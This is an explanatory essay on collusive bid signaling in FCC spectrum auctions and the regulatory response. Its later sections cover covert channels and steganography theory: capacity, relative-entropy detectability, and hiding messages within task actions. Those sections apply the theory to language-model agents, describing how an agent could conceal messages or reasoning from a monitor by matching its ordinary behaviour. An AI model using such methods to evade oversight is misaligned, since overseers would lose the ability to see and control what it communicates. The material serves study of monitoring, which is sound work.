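The auction raised more than $2 billion, so these losses were less than 1 percent of revenue. Coded bouts account for about $4 million of either estimate. The largest loss was on the D license in Seattle, which AT&T won through uncoded retaliation. Without Seattle, the higher estimate would fall from $17.5 million to about $6 million.

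The losses look larger when compared with the total sale price of the licenses concerned, about $30 million. But the forecasts explained only about 30 percent of the variation in prices when fitted by ordinary least squares, so a prediction for any one license could be far off. Cramton and Schwartz thought margins of error for the totals would mean little and did not calculate them.

As a check, they estimated that if bidding on these licenses had continued, two more raises of 10 percent would have brought in another $6.3 million, and six would have brought in $23.3 million. Six is a reasonable assumption, judging by Lubbock, where High Plains gave up the F license to Mercury for $2.33 million. High Plains later paid $2.38 million for another license there without the discounts and cheap credit that small companies received on F licenses. Those benefits roughly doubled what a company could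 afford to bid, so High Plains might have bid up to about $4.76 million for the F license, which would have taken seven or eight more raises.

Retaliation also brought the seller some money, because punished companies often had to pay more to get their licenses back. Suppose a company has the high bid on a license at $100,000, a rival punishes it by bidding $110,000, and the company then wins the license for $121,000. The government gains $21,000. Adding up such cases, Cramton and Schwartz estimated a gain of $5.5 million. Depending on the method, prices in punished markets were about 20 to 50 percent higher than the markets' other characteristics would suggest.

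### What the direct estimate leaves out

A small direct loss does not show that signaling was harmless. Companies signaled when a rival was already pushing up the price of a license they wanted, so the licenses they won this way were often unusually contested. In Cramton and Schwartz's simplest analysis, F licenses won by signaling cost about 50 percent more per resident than otherwise similar ones, although this difference weakened when they allowed for the link with D and E prices. Strong competition for a license probably led to both the signaling and the high price, so the comparison does not show that signaling raised prices. This is a selection problem, because the licenses won by signaling differed from the others in ways that also affected their price.

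The detection method made the problem worse because a long fight left enough evidence to count as a bout, while a rival that backed down after one uncoded bid might not. The price of the contested license usually kept rising over several rounds of fighting.

A threat can also keep prices low without anyone carrying it out, as in Milgrom's example. Fox and Bajari describe a bidder that would benefit from adding a license to those it already holds but does not bid for it because a rival might raise the prices of its other licenses. The seller loses the extra bids, but a search of the record for retaliation finds nothing.

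Cramton and Schwartz compare this to price wars between companies in an ordinary market. Prices are low during a price war, but the threat of one can keep them high the rest of the time. Someone who looked only at the wars would conclude that the threat did not work. In an auction, the colluders are buyers, so retaliation raises prices where it happens, and the threat of it can keep them low elsewhere.

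### Did signaling bidders pay less?

Cramton and Schwartz looked for this indirect effect by comparing the companies that signaled regularly with the rest. Six of the 153 registered bidders signaled regularly: 21st Century, AT&T, Mercury, NorthCoast, Omnipoint and USWest. They won 476 of the 1,479 licenses, which made up about 40 percent of the spectrum measured by the population it covered. AT&T alone won 223 licenses.

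On the D and E licenses, the six paid an average of $2.52 per resident and other bidders paid $4.34. On the F licenses, the averages were almost the same, at $1.67 and $1.65. The D and E gap is partly due to Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16 per resident. Without Sprint, the average for the other bidders falls to $3.58.

Cramton and Schwartz then used ordinary least squares to adjust for the characteristics of each market, treating Sprint separately on the D and E licenses. On D and E, the adjusted prices were $3.06 for signaling bidders and $4.41 for others. On F, they were $1.23 for signaling bidders and $1.47 for others. Cramton and Schwartz report these differences as 36 and 18 percent, calculated relative to the midpoint between the two prices. Measured the usual way, relative to what other bidders paid, the discounts are about 31 and 16 percent.

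The F difference is also less certain, because in this analysis it was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. The D and E difference was significant at the 5 percent level. It compares the average price of the D and E licenses in markets where at least one of the six signaling companies won one of them with the average in markets where none did. It is not strictly a comparison of what two sets of companies paid, because in some markets in the first group, a company that did not signal won the other license.

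These estimates come from the paper's 1999 version. In the abstract of the 2002 published version, Cramton and Schwartz say that the signaling bidders won more than 40 percent of the spectrum and "paid significantly less," but they don't say how much less. Cramton repeats the main result and the count of six bidders and 476 licenses in *Spectrum Auctions*, a 2002 handbook chapter.

If signaling caused the whole difference, the indirect loss would be far greater than the direct one. The D and E markets where signaling bidders won at least one license held 64 percent of a population of about 260 million, and each market had one D and one E license. At $1.35 per resident per license, the loss would be about $450 million, or around a fifth of the auction's revenue. Cramton and Schwartz give no figure for the indirect loss and say only that it may be large.

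But the comparison cannot show that signaling was the cause. The six companies may have differed from the others in patience, skill or flexibility about which licenses they needed, and any of these could have lowered the prices they paid. Large bidders may also have asked for less simply to keep prices down, as in the two-item auction described earlier, a practice economists call demand reduction. A large company that stops bidding wherever prices rise will tend to win licenses that stayed cheap.

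There is some evidence that bidders in other FCC auctions also held back to keep prices down. Cramton describes a case in which a large bidder failed to make its down payment and the FCC resold its licenses. NextWave had been the biggest winner in the original auction but had not been the second-highest bidder on any of these licenses. In the resale it bought 60 percent of the spectrum, perhaps because its bids could no longer raise the price of the licenses it had already won.

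Demand reduction by AT&T cannot explain the whole difference in the DEF auction, though. The other five signaling bidders paid an average of $2.07 per resident for their D and E licenses, less than the $2.77 AT&T paid. The comparison could also understate the effect of signaling. When two companies divide up licenses, the one that never sent a signal can also get its licenses cheaply. Its low prices would reduce the average for the nonsignaling group and make the gap look smaller.

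A more direct test is whether bidders avoided companies that were known to retaliate. The D and E licenses in each market were nearly interchangeable, so a bidder that did not care which company it bid against should have chosen the cheaper one. In slides on their work, Cramton and Schwartz looked at cases where the cheaper license belonged to AT&T and the other cost at least 50 percent more. Bidders chose the more expensive license 26.5 percent of the time. When the cheaper license belonged to one of five smaller companies, they did so 14.6 percent of the time, although this figure is based on only 48 bids.

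Bidders thus seem to have been more reluctant to challenge AT&T, which would make sense if they feared retaliation. But AT&T was also much richer than most of its rivals, so some may have avoided its licenses simply because they expected to be outbid.

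## Did penalties and new bidding rules stop the signaling?

The FCC received High Plains's complaint about Mercury seven weeks before the DEF auction closed. Mercury called its bidding codes a "common practice." The dispute lasted more than five years, and Mercury kept its licenses.

### The case against Mercury

High Plains argued that Mercury's codes violated the FCC's anti-collusion rule. From the time companies applied to bid until the winners made their down payments, the rule barred them from "disclosing in any manner the substance of their bids or bidding strategies" to one another.

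In the trade publication RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*, Mercury's lawyer, Tom Gutierrez, made the good point that every public bid discloses the substance of a bid, so read literally, the rule is broken by every company in an open auction whenever it bids. The FCC wanted bidders to learn from each other's prices, so to apply the rule to codes, it had to separate what a bid was supposed to reveal from what the bidder had added.

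In December 1996 the FCC told all bidders about the complaint and asked them to review the rule, but took no position on whether coded bids violated it. Mercury stopped placing coded bids after this notice, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Reconsideration* (1997). Gutierrez said Mercury had stopped a month earlier. By either date, High Plains had already given up on the F license in Lubbock.

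After the auction, High Plains asked the FCC to deny Mercury all 32 licenses it had won. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997), issued that August, the FCC found evidence of coded bidding in nine of those markets, including Lubbock. It granted the other 23 licenses and held back those nine. In October, in *Mercury PCS II, LLC*, the FCC proposed a forfeiture (a civil penalty) of $650,000, or $50,000 for each of 13 bids.

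About a week later the FCC granted the nine remaining licenses. It reasoned that breaking a rule does not disqualify a company from holding a license unless the violation raises serious doubts about the company's honesty or reliability. Mercury had openly admitted using trailing numbers, and the FCC saw no reason to doubt that the company had believed the practice was allowed.

Mercury contested the forfeiture, and the FCC withdrew it in 1998, concluding that the rule had not given Mercury fair warning. The neutral notice of December 1996 did not provide that warning either, because bidders could reasonably have taken it to mean that the FCC was undecided.

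High Plains then went to court to have the Lubbock license auctioned again, but it lost in the D.C. Circuit in *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002). The judges thought the rule "probably did prohibit" Mercury's conduct, but they only had to decide whether the FCC had been reasonable in finding the rule unclear, and they held that it had. Before the auction, the FCC had recognized that open bidding could help companies enforce a deal made elsewhere, but it had not considered that they might make the deal through the bids themselves.

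The investigations also produced direct evidence, which Cramton and Schwartz did not have, of what Mercury's codes meant. The executive in charge of Mercury's bidding strategy admitted that the company had used the codes to threaten other bidders. In a deposition quoted by the D.C. Circuit, a Mercury representative described the message to High Plains as "fixing to come blister their butt in Amarillo." The same representative had earlier declared that the codes were meant only to bluff or confuse rivals. The court did not consider the contradiction because High Plains had not first raised it with the FCC.

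The FCC's decisions probably mattered more for later auctions than for Mercury. After the agency stated in 1997 that such codes disclosed bidding strategy, future bidders could hardly claim they had no warning.

### When does an exchange of bids become an agreement?

The FCC's rule covered disclosure, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998), which also covers the Mercury case, explains how bids could create one. It treats a code bid as an offer to stop bidding on one license if the rival stopped bidding on another. The rival accepted by stopping, and the sender then stopped bidding as it had offered.

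A company may stop bidding because the price has passed what it is willing to pay. The government therefore alleged in each case that the rival was willing to pay more and would have kept bidding without the agreement.

In the 21st Century case, its rival, Mercury, also appeared to acknowledge the offer. The two companies were outbidding each other for the F license in Indianapolis, market 204. In round 123, 21st Century outbid Mercury in Baton Rouge and Biloxi, where it had never bid before, and ended both bids in 204. Mercury took both licenses back in the next round with bids that also ended in 204. The Department of Justice interpreted the repeated digits as confirmation that Mercury had understood. Mercury did not bid on Indianapolis again, and 21st Century stopped bidding on the other two licenses.

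A company that gives in to a threat has less clearly agreed to anything. High Plains stopped bidding on Lubbock and within a week asked the FCC to disqualify Mercury, yet the government said the two companies had reached an agreement. High Plains may simply have decided that Lubbock was not worth a fight over Amarillo. In that case, its behavior was closer to Milgrom's example, in which each bidder leaves the other's license alone because it expects retaliation. No court had to choose between these interpretations, because all three defendants agreed to settle.

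The proposed judgments would last ten years. They would prohibit any agreement with another applicant to fix the price of licenses or divide them up, except for joint ventures that the FCC allowed and knew about. They would also prohibit any bid containing "license-identifying information," which meant a number, letter, code or description that designated a license or linked licenses. This second ban made enforcement easier, because the government could act against a coded bid without proving that a rival had agreed to anything. But a company could still punish a rival with a bid in round thousands, provided that this did not lead to an agreement.

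Each defendant also had to appoint an antitrust compliance officer and give a copy of the judgment to everyone involved in setting its bids. Those employees had to certify in writing that they understood a violation could lead to a conviction for criminal contempt.

As the injured party, the United States could have sought damages. The Department of Justice decided not to because a damages claim would probably have required a full trial, and it considered the cost and risk unjustified when the settlements already prohibited the conduct. Damages would also have been hard to calculate, because the government would have needed to show what the licenses in Toledo, Lubbock and Indianapolis would have sold for without the signaling. Cramton and Schwartz's estimates of such prices were very uncertain.

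### A voicemail instead of a code

The FCC proposed larger penalties for two companies whose executives had contacted each other directly. In round 24, on September 19, 1996, USWest outbid Western PCS for the E license in Olympia, Washington. The head of USWest's auction team had wanted to avoid bidding against Western, which he considered vindictive. He left a voicemail for an acquaintance on Western's auction team, saying that USWest had placed one of its bids by mistake. The acquaintance replied with a message, and the two spoke by phone a day or so later.

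Western then stayed out of Olympia for almost 30 rounds, while USWest bid repeatedly against a third company, Whidbey Telephone. When Western returned and took the lead in round 56, USWest stopped bidding. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (1998), addressed to USWest, also reports that in the 20 rounds after the voicemail, USWest started bidding in 33 new markets and Western in 11, and that neither challenged a license the other held.

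The FCC proposed a $1.2 million forfeiture for USWest, with $100,000 each for the voicemail and the call and $1 million for failing to report them for months. It proposed the same total for Western on the same day. Western maintained that its executive had seen the call as "something of a non-event" and that the call had not affected the company's bidding. The FCC considered disclosing the information a violation whether or not anyone used it.

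The proposed penalty per message was therefore only twice as high for direct contact as for a code. But the voicemail put other bidders at a disadvantage that a code would not have. Only Western knew that USWest did not want Olympia, and Whidbey spent time and money responding to USWest's insincere bids. Every company in the auction could see the codes in Mercury's bids, and the numbers gave High Plains grounds for a complaint.

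The private message was also harder to discover. The bidding record showed USWest's bid on Olympia but not the explanation that followed. The conversation became known only after the Justice Department demanded information from both companies in 1997 and their lawyers questioned the people involved.

### Taking away the digits

Penalties depend on someone detecting a signal and proving what it meant. Starting with Auction 16, the FCC also made codes harder to send by replacing typed bids with click-box bidding, in which companies choose from a short list of amounts. According to Bajari and Yeo, the change addressed both coded bids and typing errors, since some bidders had accidentally added an extra zero and bid ten times what they intended.

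The usual list had nine amounts. The lowest was the minimum acceptable bid, and the others were 1.1 times that minimum, 1.2 times and so on, with rounding. A choice among nine amounts carries at most about 3.2 bits, too few for a single bid to identify one of 493 markets. In the three later auctions that Bajari and Yeo studied, the FCC also limited each company to withdrawing bids in at most two rounds, which left little room for Omnipoint's tactic of bidding and withdrawing.

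Companies could still retaliate without a code. In the FCC's 2006 auction, T-Mobile had been the high bidder for a Hawaii license since round 55, and the much smaller Cavalier Wireless had led in Columbia, Missouri, since round 62. Cavalier then bid on Hawaii. In round 117, T-Mobile took back Hawaii and also bid on Columbia, its only bid there in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again. According to Bajari and Yeo, the episode closely resembles the contest between USWest and McLeod, except that the bids contained no coded digits.

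A list of fixed bid amounts would not necessarily have stopped Mannesmann's signal in the 1999 German auction that Klemperer describes, either. The signal needed only a gap of one minimum raise between the prices of two sets of blocks. If all ten blocks had had the same minimum price and the listed amounts had risen in steps of 10 percent, Mannesmann could have bid the lowest amount on five blocks and the next amount on the other five. A minimum raise by T-Mobil on the lower-priced blocks would again have made the prices equal. Bidders can therefore signal through prices without using spare digits, but they can send only simple messages, such as a proposal to split the blocks evenly between two bidders.

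### Hiding the bidders' names

T-Mobile could punish Cavalier because it knew who had outbid it and which licenses Cavalier held. Anonymous bidding withholds this information during the auction. A 1994 rule already let the FCC decide before each auction whether to reveal bidders' identities, so the agency could have hidden them in the DEF auction.

The FCC came close to hiding bidders' identities in 2006. It said it would reveal them only if there was enough competition, meaning that the companies were initially eligible to bid for a combined total of at least three times the spectrum for sale. The ratio was 3.04, so T-Mobile and Cavalier could see each other's names.

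In the 2008 auction of 700-megahertz spectrum, the FCC published only the highest bid on each license after each round. It withheld the bidders' identities, the losing bids and each company's remaining eligibility until the auction ended. The FCC still had the full record and could investigate afterward.

Verizon, Google and a coalition of public-interest groups supported the change. MetroPCS and others objected that it would hurt small companies, whose lenders were reassured by seeing which other companies were bidding. Peter Cramton, who had helped expose the coded bids, argued on AT&T's behalf that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. Alltel proposed a compromise in which the FCC would at least reveal changes in each bidder's eligibility.

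Anonymous bidding is more effective when combined with click-box bidding, because companies that can type any amount can use the digits to reveal who they are. NorthCoast's habit of ending bids in 011 would have identified it, as would the digits GTE used to spell its name.

### What changed in the bidding?

Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions held under different rules. They looked for bids well above the required minimum, which can signal to rivals or intimidate them, and for companies raising their own standing high bids.

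| Auction | Amounts allowed | Identities during bidding | Bids placed | Exactly the minimum | More than 5% above the minimum | Raises of own bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any | Shown | 27,763 | 51.3% | 4.3% | 2.04% |
| C and F block resale, 2000–01 | Nine | Shown | 19,798 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.23% |
| Advanced wireless, 2006 | Nine | Shown | 16,197 | 98.5% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
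| 700 megahertz, 2008 | One to three | Hidden | 36,418 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.77% |

The largest change came with click-box bidding, which made bidders choose from a list of nine amounts. In the C block auction, about 44 percent of bids had exceeded the minimum by 5 percent or less. These small extra amounts could contain a code, a signature or a dollar added to avoid a tie. Nearly all of them disappeared under click-box bidding, largely because the next amount above the minimum was about 10 percent higher.

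The decline in large raises is more informative, because the list still allowed them. They fell from 4.3 percent of bids to about 1 percent and remained at that level in 2006. The further drop in 2008 is weak evidence about the effect of anonymity, because the FCC had also cut the number of allowed amounts. Companies raised their own bids more often in 2008 than in the two previous auctions, which does not fit a steady trend toward simpler bidding.

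Bajari and Yeo also tested whether companies bid straightforwardly, meaning that in each round they bid the minimum on whatever licenses they would most like to win at current prices. Nobody outside a company knows what licenses are worth to it, but its choices still have to be consistent. Suppose it pursues the set of licenses *A* in one round and the set *B* in the next, and let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the prices in the two rounds. If it preferred *A* at the first prices and *B* at the second, then

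*P*₂(*B*) − *P*₂(*A*) ≤ *P*₁(*B*) − *P*₁(*A*).

In other words, a company should not switch to a set that has become more expensive relative to the one it was pursuing. For each round, the economists calculated how many of the companies that changed their set of licenses passed this test. In the C block auction, which lasted more than 180 rounds, some failed in almost every round before round 93. In the 2008 auction, all of them passed in most rounds after round 33. The results of the other two auctions were in between.

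This result seems to support the rule changes, but the test can miss retaliation. If a company keeps pursuing the same licenses and adds one whose price has not changed, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the company passes. A punishing bid like USWest's on Waterloo could therefore count as straightforward. A company can also fail the test for innocent reasons, such as a tight budget or a need for licenses that are valuable only together.

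The search for retaliation is more relevant. Under the strictest criteria, it found 38 apparent bouts in 2006 and 17 in 2008. Companies placed more than twice as many bids in 2008, so the rate fell further than the counts did, from about 2.3 to 0.5 per thousand bids. If all 17 bouts in 2008 were coincidences, and coincidences were equally common per bid in 2006, they would explain about 8 of the 38 bouts in 2006. The other 30 could be real retaliation of a kind that anonymity prevented in 2008, although the two auctions differed in other ways.

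Differences between the auctions limit the comparison. The C block was reserved for smaller companies and had no minimum opening bids, while much larger companies dominated the 2008 auction. Bajari and Yeo also did not include the DEF auction, where Cramton and Schwartz had found coded bids. Bajari and Yeo think the new rules made collusion harder, but acknowledge that bidders may have found less obvious ways to collude, or that there may have been no collusion to begin with.

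The FCC has since changed how companies bid in some auctions. In its 2020–21 sale of spectrum for 5G networks, it kept bidders' identities hidden. In the main stage, it announced a price for interchangeable blocks in each area and companies indicated how many they wanted, so a company could no longer target a particular license held by a rival. It could still try to keep prices down by asking for fewer blocks.

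## How much can be hidden in an action that is fully recorded?

The FCC's new rules gave bidders fewer ways to signal, but every bid still involved a choice, and any choice can carry information. Computer scientists and mathematicians had been studying since the 1970s how much one party can tell another when an overseer sees everything that passes between them, and whether the overseer would notice.

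### The prisoners and the warden

The mathematician Gustavus Simmons posed the best-known version of this question in 1983. Two accomplices about to be locked in separate prison cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, but his agents carry the letters and he reads every one. He allows this partly because he hopes to trick one prisoner with a forged letter. The prisoners accept his terms but insist on a way to check that each letter is genuine. They must then hide their plans in letters that look innocent. In a later version, from *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), the warden moves the prisoners to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message, even if he never learns what it said.

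A similar problem arose in arms control. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons recounts that in 1978 the United States considered a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The messages would have carried digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. But the signatures could also carry hidden information. Identifying one silo in 1,000 takes just under 10 bits, as much as the last three digits of a bid can carry.

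The earliest subliminal channels could carry only a couple of bits. By 1998, the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits. Simmons warns that a similar opportunity may arise whenever a message includes redundant information for an open purpose, such as proving who sent it or correcting errors. Bidders in spectrum auctions had similar spare room in the trailing digits of their bids.

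### Lampson's confinement problem

A decade before Simmons, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong results as evidence to demand compensation, but if it leaks the data, there will usually be no sign of it.

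In one of Lampson's examples, a program could encode a customer's private data in the amount of the bill, which the program's owner has to see. Restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" but not eliminate it. Lampson's solution was to let the customer calculate the bill from the owner's published prices. The owner could refuse the job but could no longer receive a message through the amount.

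The FCC also restricted bids in stages. Click-box bidding limited the form a bid could take, and in the 2020–21 auction the FCC announced the prices and companies chose only quantities.

A program can also signal by working the computer harder at some times than at others, which another program can detect as a change in speed. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for paths like this, which nobody intended for communication, and classed the bill as a legitimate channel. He pointed out that any effect on the computer, however small, lets a program send information reliably, though perhaps very slowly. To block the channel, the operating system could slow the program down or generate meaningless activity to hide the program's. That may take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead for customers who can tolerate some leakage. *An Application-Layer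 Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) takes the same approach to language-model agents and measures how many bits could still escape.

### Calculating capacity

Capacity is the most information a channel can carry per use, assuming the sender uses each signal as often as is best for communication. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the standard formula:

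*C* = max [*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)].

Here *H*(*X*) is the receiver's uncertainty, in bits, about which signal the sender chose, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after the receiver sees the result. If the receiver always sees exactly what the sender chose, *H*(*X*|*Y*) is zero and the capacity is log₂ *N* bits for *N* possible signals. The table applies this to the amount of a bid.

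| What the bidder can choose | Options | Capacity in bits | Bids needed to name one of 493 markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three free digits | 1,000 | 9.97 | 1 |
| One market number | 493 | 8.95 | 1 |
| One of nine increments | 9 | 3.17 | 3 |
| One of three amounts | 3 | 1.58 | 6 |
| One of two amounts | 2 | 1.00 | 9 |

Click-box bidding cut the information a bid amount could carry by about two-thirds. With nine increments to choose from, two bids allow 81 combinations and three allow 729, so three bids would have been enough to identify any market. But the companies would also have needed a codebook matching combinations to markets.

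A bidder also chooses which license to bid on. With 1,479 licenses in the DEF auction, that choice could carry up to 10.53 bits, more than the trailing digits of the bid amount. Capacity does not account for cost, however. Signaling through the choice of license would cost a company far more, because it might win a license it did not want, while the trailing digits could add at most $999 to a bid.

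Noise reduces capacity. If the receiver misreads a yes-or-no signal one time in ten, its capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. Capacity falls to zero if the receiver misreads the signal half the time.

An overseer can reduce the capacity of a covert channel by adding noise, but the noise also slows down ordinary users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database that accepts a change only if every user with higher clearance approves it. One of those users can leak information to the requester by approving or rejecting the change. Random rejections by the others make this signal harder to read. If each of 13 other users rejects 10 percent of requests, the capacity falls from 1 bit per request to about 0.15. But if all 15 people involved reject requests at that rate, an honest change needs almost five attempts on average. At a rejection rate of 30 percent, the capacity is only about 0.005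 bits per request, but an honest change needs more than 200 attempts on average.

Restricting the possible outputs avoids this kind of noise. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes passing a language model's output through a fixed step that can produce only a limited set of results. If the step allows N results, each one can carry at most log₂ N bits, regardless of what information the model has or how an attacker has manipulated it. A model can still leak a lot in total by producing many results.

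### Why a few bits can be enough

Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel with zero capacity can still carry a short message. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a noiseless channel that carries one bit per use, with each use taking twice as long as the one before. Its capacity per unit of time is zero because the delays grow so quickly, yet the sender can transmit four bits without error in 15 units of time (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). Another of their channels carries 100 bits in the first unit of time and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, but it can transmit a 100-bit secret in full.

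They therefore propose a "small message criterion" to supplement capacity. The system's operator decides how long a secret message the system can tolerate, and how quickly and accurately that message may get out. A week's delay might make a ten-bit leak harmless in one system and make no difference in another.

A message can also be short because the receiver already knows most of what it needs. Two companies competing in four markets need only 2 bits to identify one of those markets. If they are competing in just one, a yes-or-no signal is enough to convey "stop," as in NorthCoast's uncoded bids against NextWave. With the nine increments of click-box bidding, a single bid could still identify any one of up to nine disputed markets, if both companies knew the code.

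Repetition also increases how much a sender can hide. A bidder who hid one bit per round could name any market in nine rounds, and the DEF auction ran for 276 rounds. Language-model agents may exchange far more messages than that in an ordinary job.

### Would the warden notice?

A channel's capacity does not measure how hard it is to detect. To measure detectability, Cachin treated the warden's job as deciding whether a prisoner is behaving as usual or sending a hidden message. The warden can err by accusing an innocent prisoner (a false alarm) or by letting a hidden message pass (a miss).

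Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of action *x* in ordinary behavior, and *Q*(*x*) its probability when the behavior carries a message. Cachin's measure is the relative entropy between the two:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible actions. The logarithm expresses how strongly an action favors the ordinary explanation. It is 1 if the action is twice as likely in ordinary behavior, 0 if it is equally likely in both, and negative if it is more likely in message-carrying behavior. *D* is the average of this evidence when the behavior really is ordinary. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

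*D* limits how well any warden can do. Whatever method the warden uses, it sorts behavior into two groups, suspicious and unsuspicious. Sorting cannot increase the relative entropy, because it only throws away detail. A warden who never raises a false alarm puts all ordinary behavior in the unsuspicious group. Message-carrying behavior also ends up there with some probability β, which is the chance of a miss. The relative entropy between the sorted groups is then log₂(1/β). Since this cannot exceed *D*,

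β ≥ 2^(−*D*).

Suppose *D* is 0.01 bits per action. After one action, the chance of a miss is at least 2^(−0.01), or about 0.993. The values of *D* add up over independent actions, so this lower bound falls to 0.5 after 100 actions and to about 0.001 after 1,000.

The bound is the lowest possible miss rate, and the real one may be much higher, so a warden with a log of 1,000 actions will not necessarily catch 999 message-senders in 1,000. An agent might ordinarily pick between two equally good phrasings with equal probability, but pick the first 56 percent of the time when it is sending a message. This gives a *D* of about 0.01. Every possible sequence of the two phrasings could also occur in ordinary behavior, so a warden who must never accuse an innocent agent can never accuse anyone, and misses every message, however long the log.

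The warden does much better by accepting some false alarms. If the warden raises an alarm whenever the first phrasing appears more than 530 times in 1,000, about 3 percent of innocent agents will trigger it by chance and about 3 percent of message-senders will escape it. With a fixed limit on false alarms, the lowest achievable miss rate eventually falls exponentially as the number of independent actions grows, at a rate that *D* determines. But from a single action, at a *D* of 0.01, a warden who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 percent can catch at most about 8 percent of hidden messages.

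The same example shows that detectability and capacity are different. A choice that comes out 56 to 44 can carry 0.99 bits, so 1,000 such choices could carry about 990. If the sender kept the split at exactly 50 to 50, with no pattern in the sequence, the choices could carry 1,000 bits and *D* would be zero.

When *D* is zero, a longer log does not help the warden, because *D* multiplied by any number of actions is still zero. The warden can do no better than guess without looking at the log. But the whole sequence of actions has to match ordinary behavior, not just the frequency of each one. An agent that strictly alternated between the two phrasings would be easy to distinguish from one that chose at random, even though it would use each half the time.

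### Knowing what is ordinary

All these calculations assume that the warden knows *P*, the probabilities of ordinary behavior. Cachin makes the same assumption in most of his analysis and warns that the results are only as good as their model of real behavior. For instance, encrypted text that looks like random bits would be perfectly hidden if prisoners ordinarily sent each other random bits, but he notes that no warden would allow that.

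Anwar and colleagues argue that assuming a known *P* is circular for an agent's written reasoning. A monitor needs examples without hidden messages to establish what harmless reasoning looks like, but picking out those examples is the very task the monitor needs them for. Harmless reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so examples from one model may not represent another. Researchers have therefore developed measures for language models that do not depend on a known *P*.

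Knowing *P* matters because the size of a change is a poor guide to how easy it is to detect. Cachin gives the example of a long string of bits that normally has an even number of ones. A sender encrypts a one-bit message and puts it in the string, leaving an odd number of ones. The string has barely changed, and nobody without the key can read the message. But anyone who knows that the number should be even can detect the change every time, and *D* is infinite. USWest's 378 also barely changed its bid, but it stood out among bids in round thousands.

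The sender has the same difficulty as the warden, because imitating ordinary behavior perfectly requires knowing exactly what it is. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) gives this as a reason to doubt that perfect hiding will ever be achievable in complex material such as digital images. If the imitation is imperfect, the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of material, rather than in direct proportion to it, as it would with perfect hiding.

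This is roughly because evidence of small disturbances grows with the square of their frequency. If a sender disturbs a small fraction *f* of *n* actions, the total evidence is proportional to *nf*². To keep it constant as *n* grows, the sender has to reduce *f* in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the number of disturbed actions, *nf*, grows only as √*n*. With 100 times as many actions, the sender can hide about 10 times as much. The 2009 proof makes specific assumptions about the material and how the sender changes it. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) presents the law as a general result for imperfect steganography with images, where a sender who exceeds the limit is almost certain to be caught eventually.

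A long log therefore helps the monitor when the sender imitates ordinary behavior imperfectly. A sender who knew exactly what ordinary behavior looks like could make the log useless for detection, but when the behavior is as complicated as an agent's work, the sender may find that knowledge as hard to get as the monitor does.

### Sending a message through a task

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender whose actions, unlike the letters and bits in these examples, also serve another purpose. The sender receives a message and then performs an unrelated task, such as playing a video game. A receiver watches every action and guesses the message. Their shared score is the task reward plus a bonus, ζ, for a correct guess.

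In their simplest example, the sender has one of two equally likely messages and takes one of three actions, worth 4, 3 and 0. A correct guess by the receiver adds a bonus of ζ. If the sender ignores the message and always takes the best action, it earns 4 and the receiver guesses correctly half the time, for an average score of 4 + ζ/2. If it instead uses the best action for one message and the second-best for the other, it earns 3.5 on average and the receiver always guesses correctly, for a score of 3.5 + ζ. Sending the message is therefore worthwhile if ζ is greater than 1. If the second-best action were worth 3.99, any ζ above 0.01 would be enough, which is closer to the situation of a bidder who adds a few hundred dollars in trailing digits.

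If an ordinary agent always takes the best action, the second-best action reveals the sender to a warden. *D* is 1 bit in this case, so the bound on the chance of a miss is one-half. The warden can reach that bound with no false alarms by raising the alarm whenever the second-best action appears. Over ten independent tasks, the chance of missing the sender falls to about 1 in 1,000.

The signal becomes undetectable if the agent ordinarily chooses at random between the two better actions, taking each half the time. The message can then determine the choice without changing the frequencies, as with the commuter who tossed a coin. The average reward is 3.5, and the agent has to accept this lower reward even when it has nothing to send, because a switch from always taking the best action to varying its actions would be noticeable. If several actions are equally good, varying them does not lower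 the reward.

Sokota and colleagues' method generalizes this idea. They first train an agent to do well at a task while keeping its actions as varied as possible, with a setting that controls the balance between the two. They then let the message influence the agent's choices, while keeping each action as likely as before when averaged over all possible messages, and the average reward stays the same. The receiver knows how the agent ordinarily behaves and uses each action to narrow down the possible messages.

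They tested the method in a four-by-four grid world, where an agent had eight moves to reach the opposite corner. The shortest route takes six moves, and 20 routes are that short. Many longer ones use the spare moves. With 128 possible messages, or 7 bits, the method achieved optimal or nearly optimal results on both the task and the message. A more conventional learning agent, paired with an ideal receiver, got the message across only slightly more than half the time.

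The researchers also used two much longer tasks. In Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the message was a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 bits. In the video game Pong, the image was 22 by 22 pixels, or 484 bits. At some settings the receiver recovered the images perfectly while the agent achieved the best possible average score. Many moves in these games evidently make little difference to the outcome, so the agent can use them to encode a long message.

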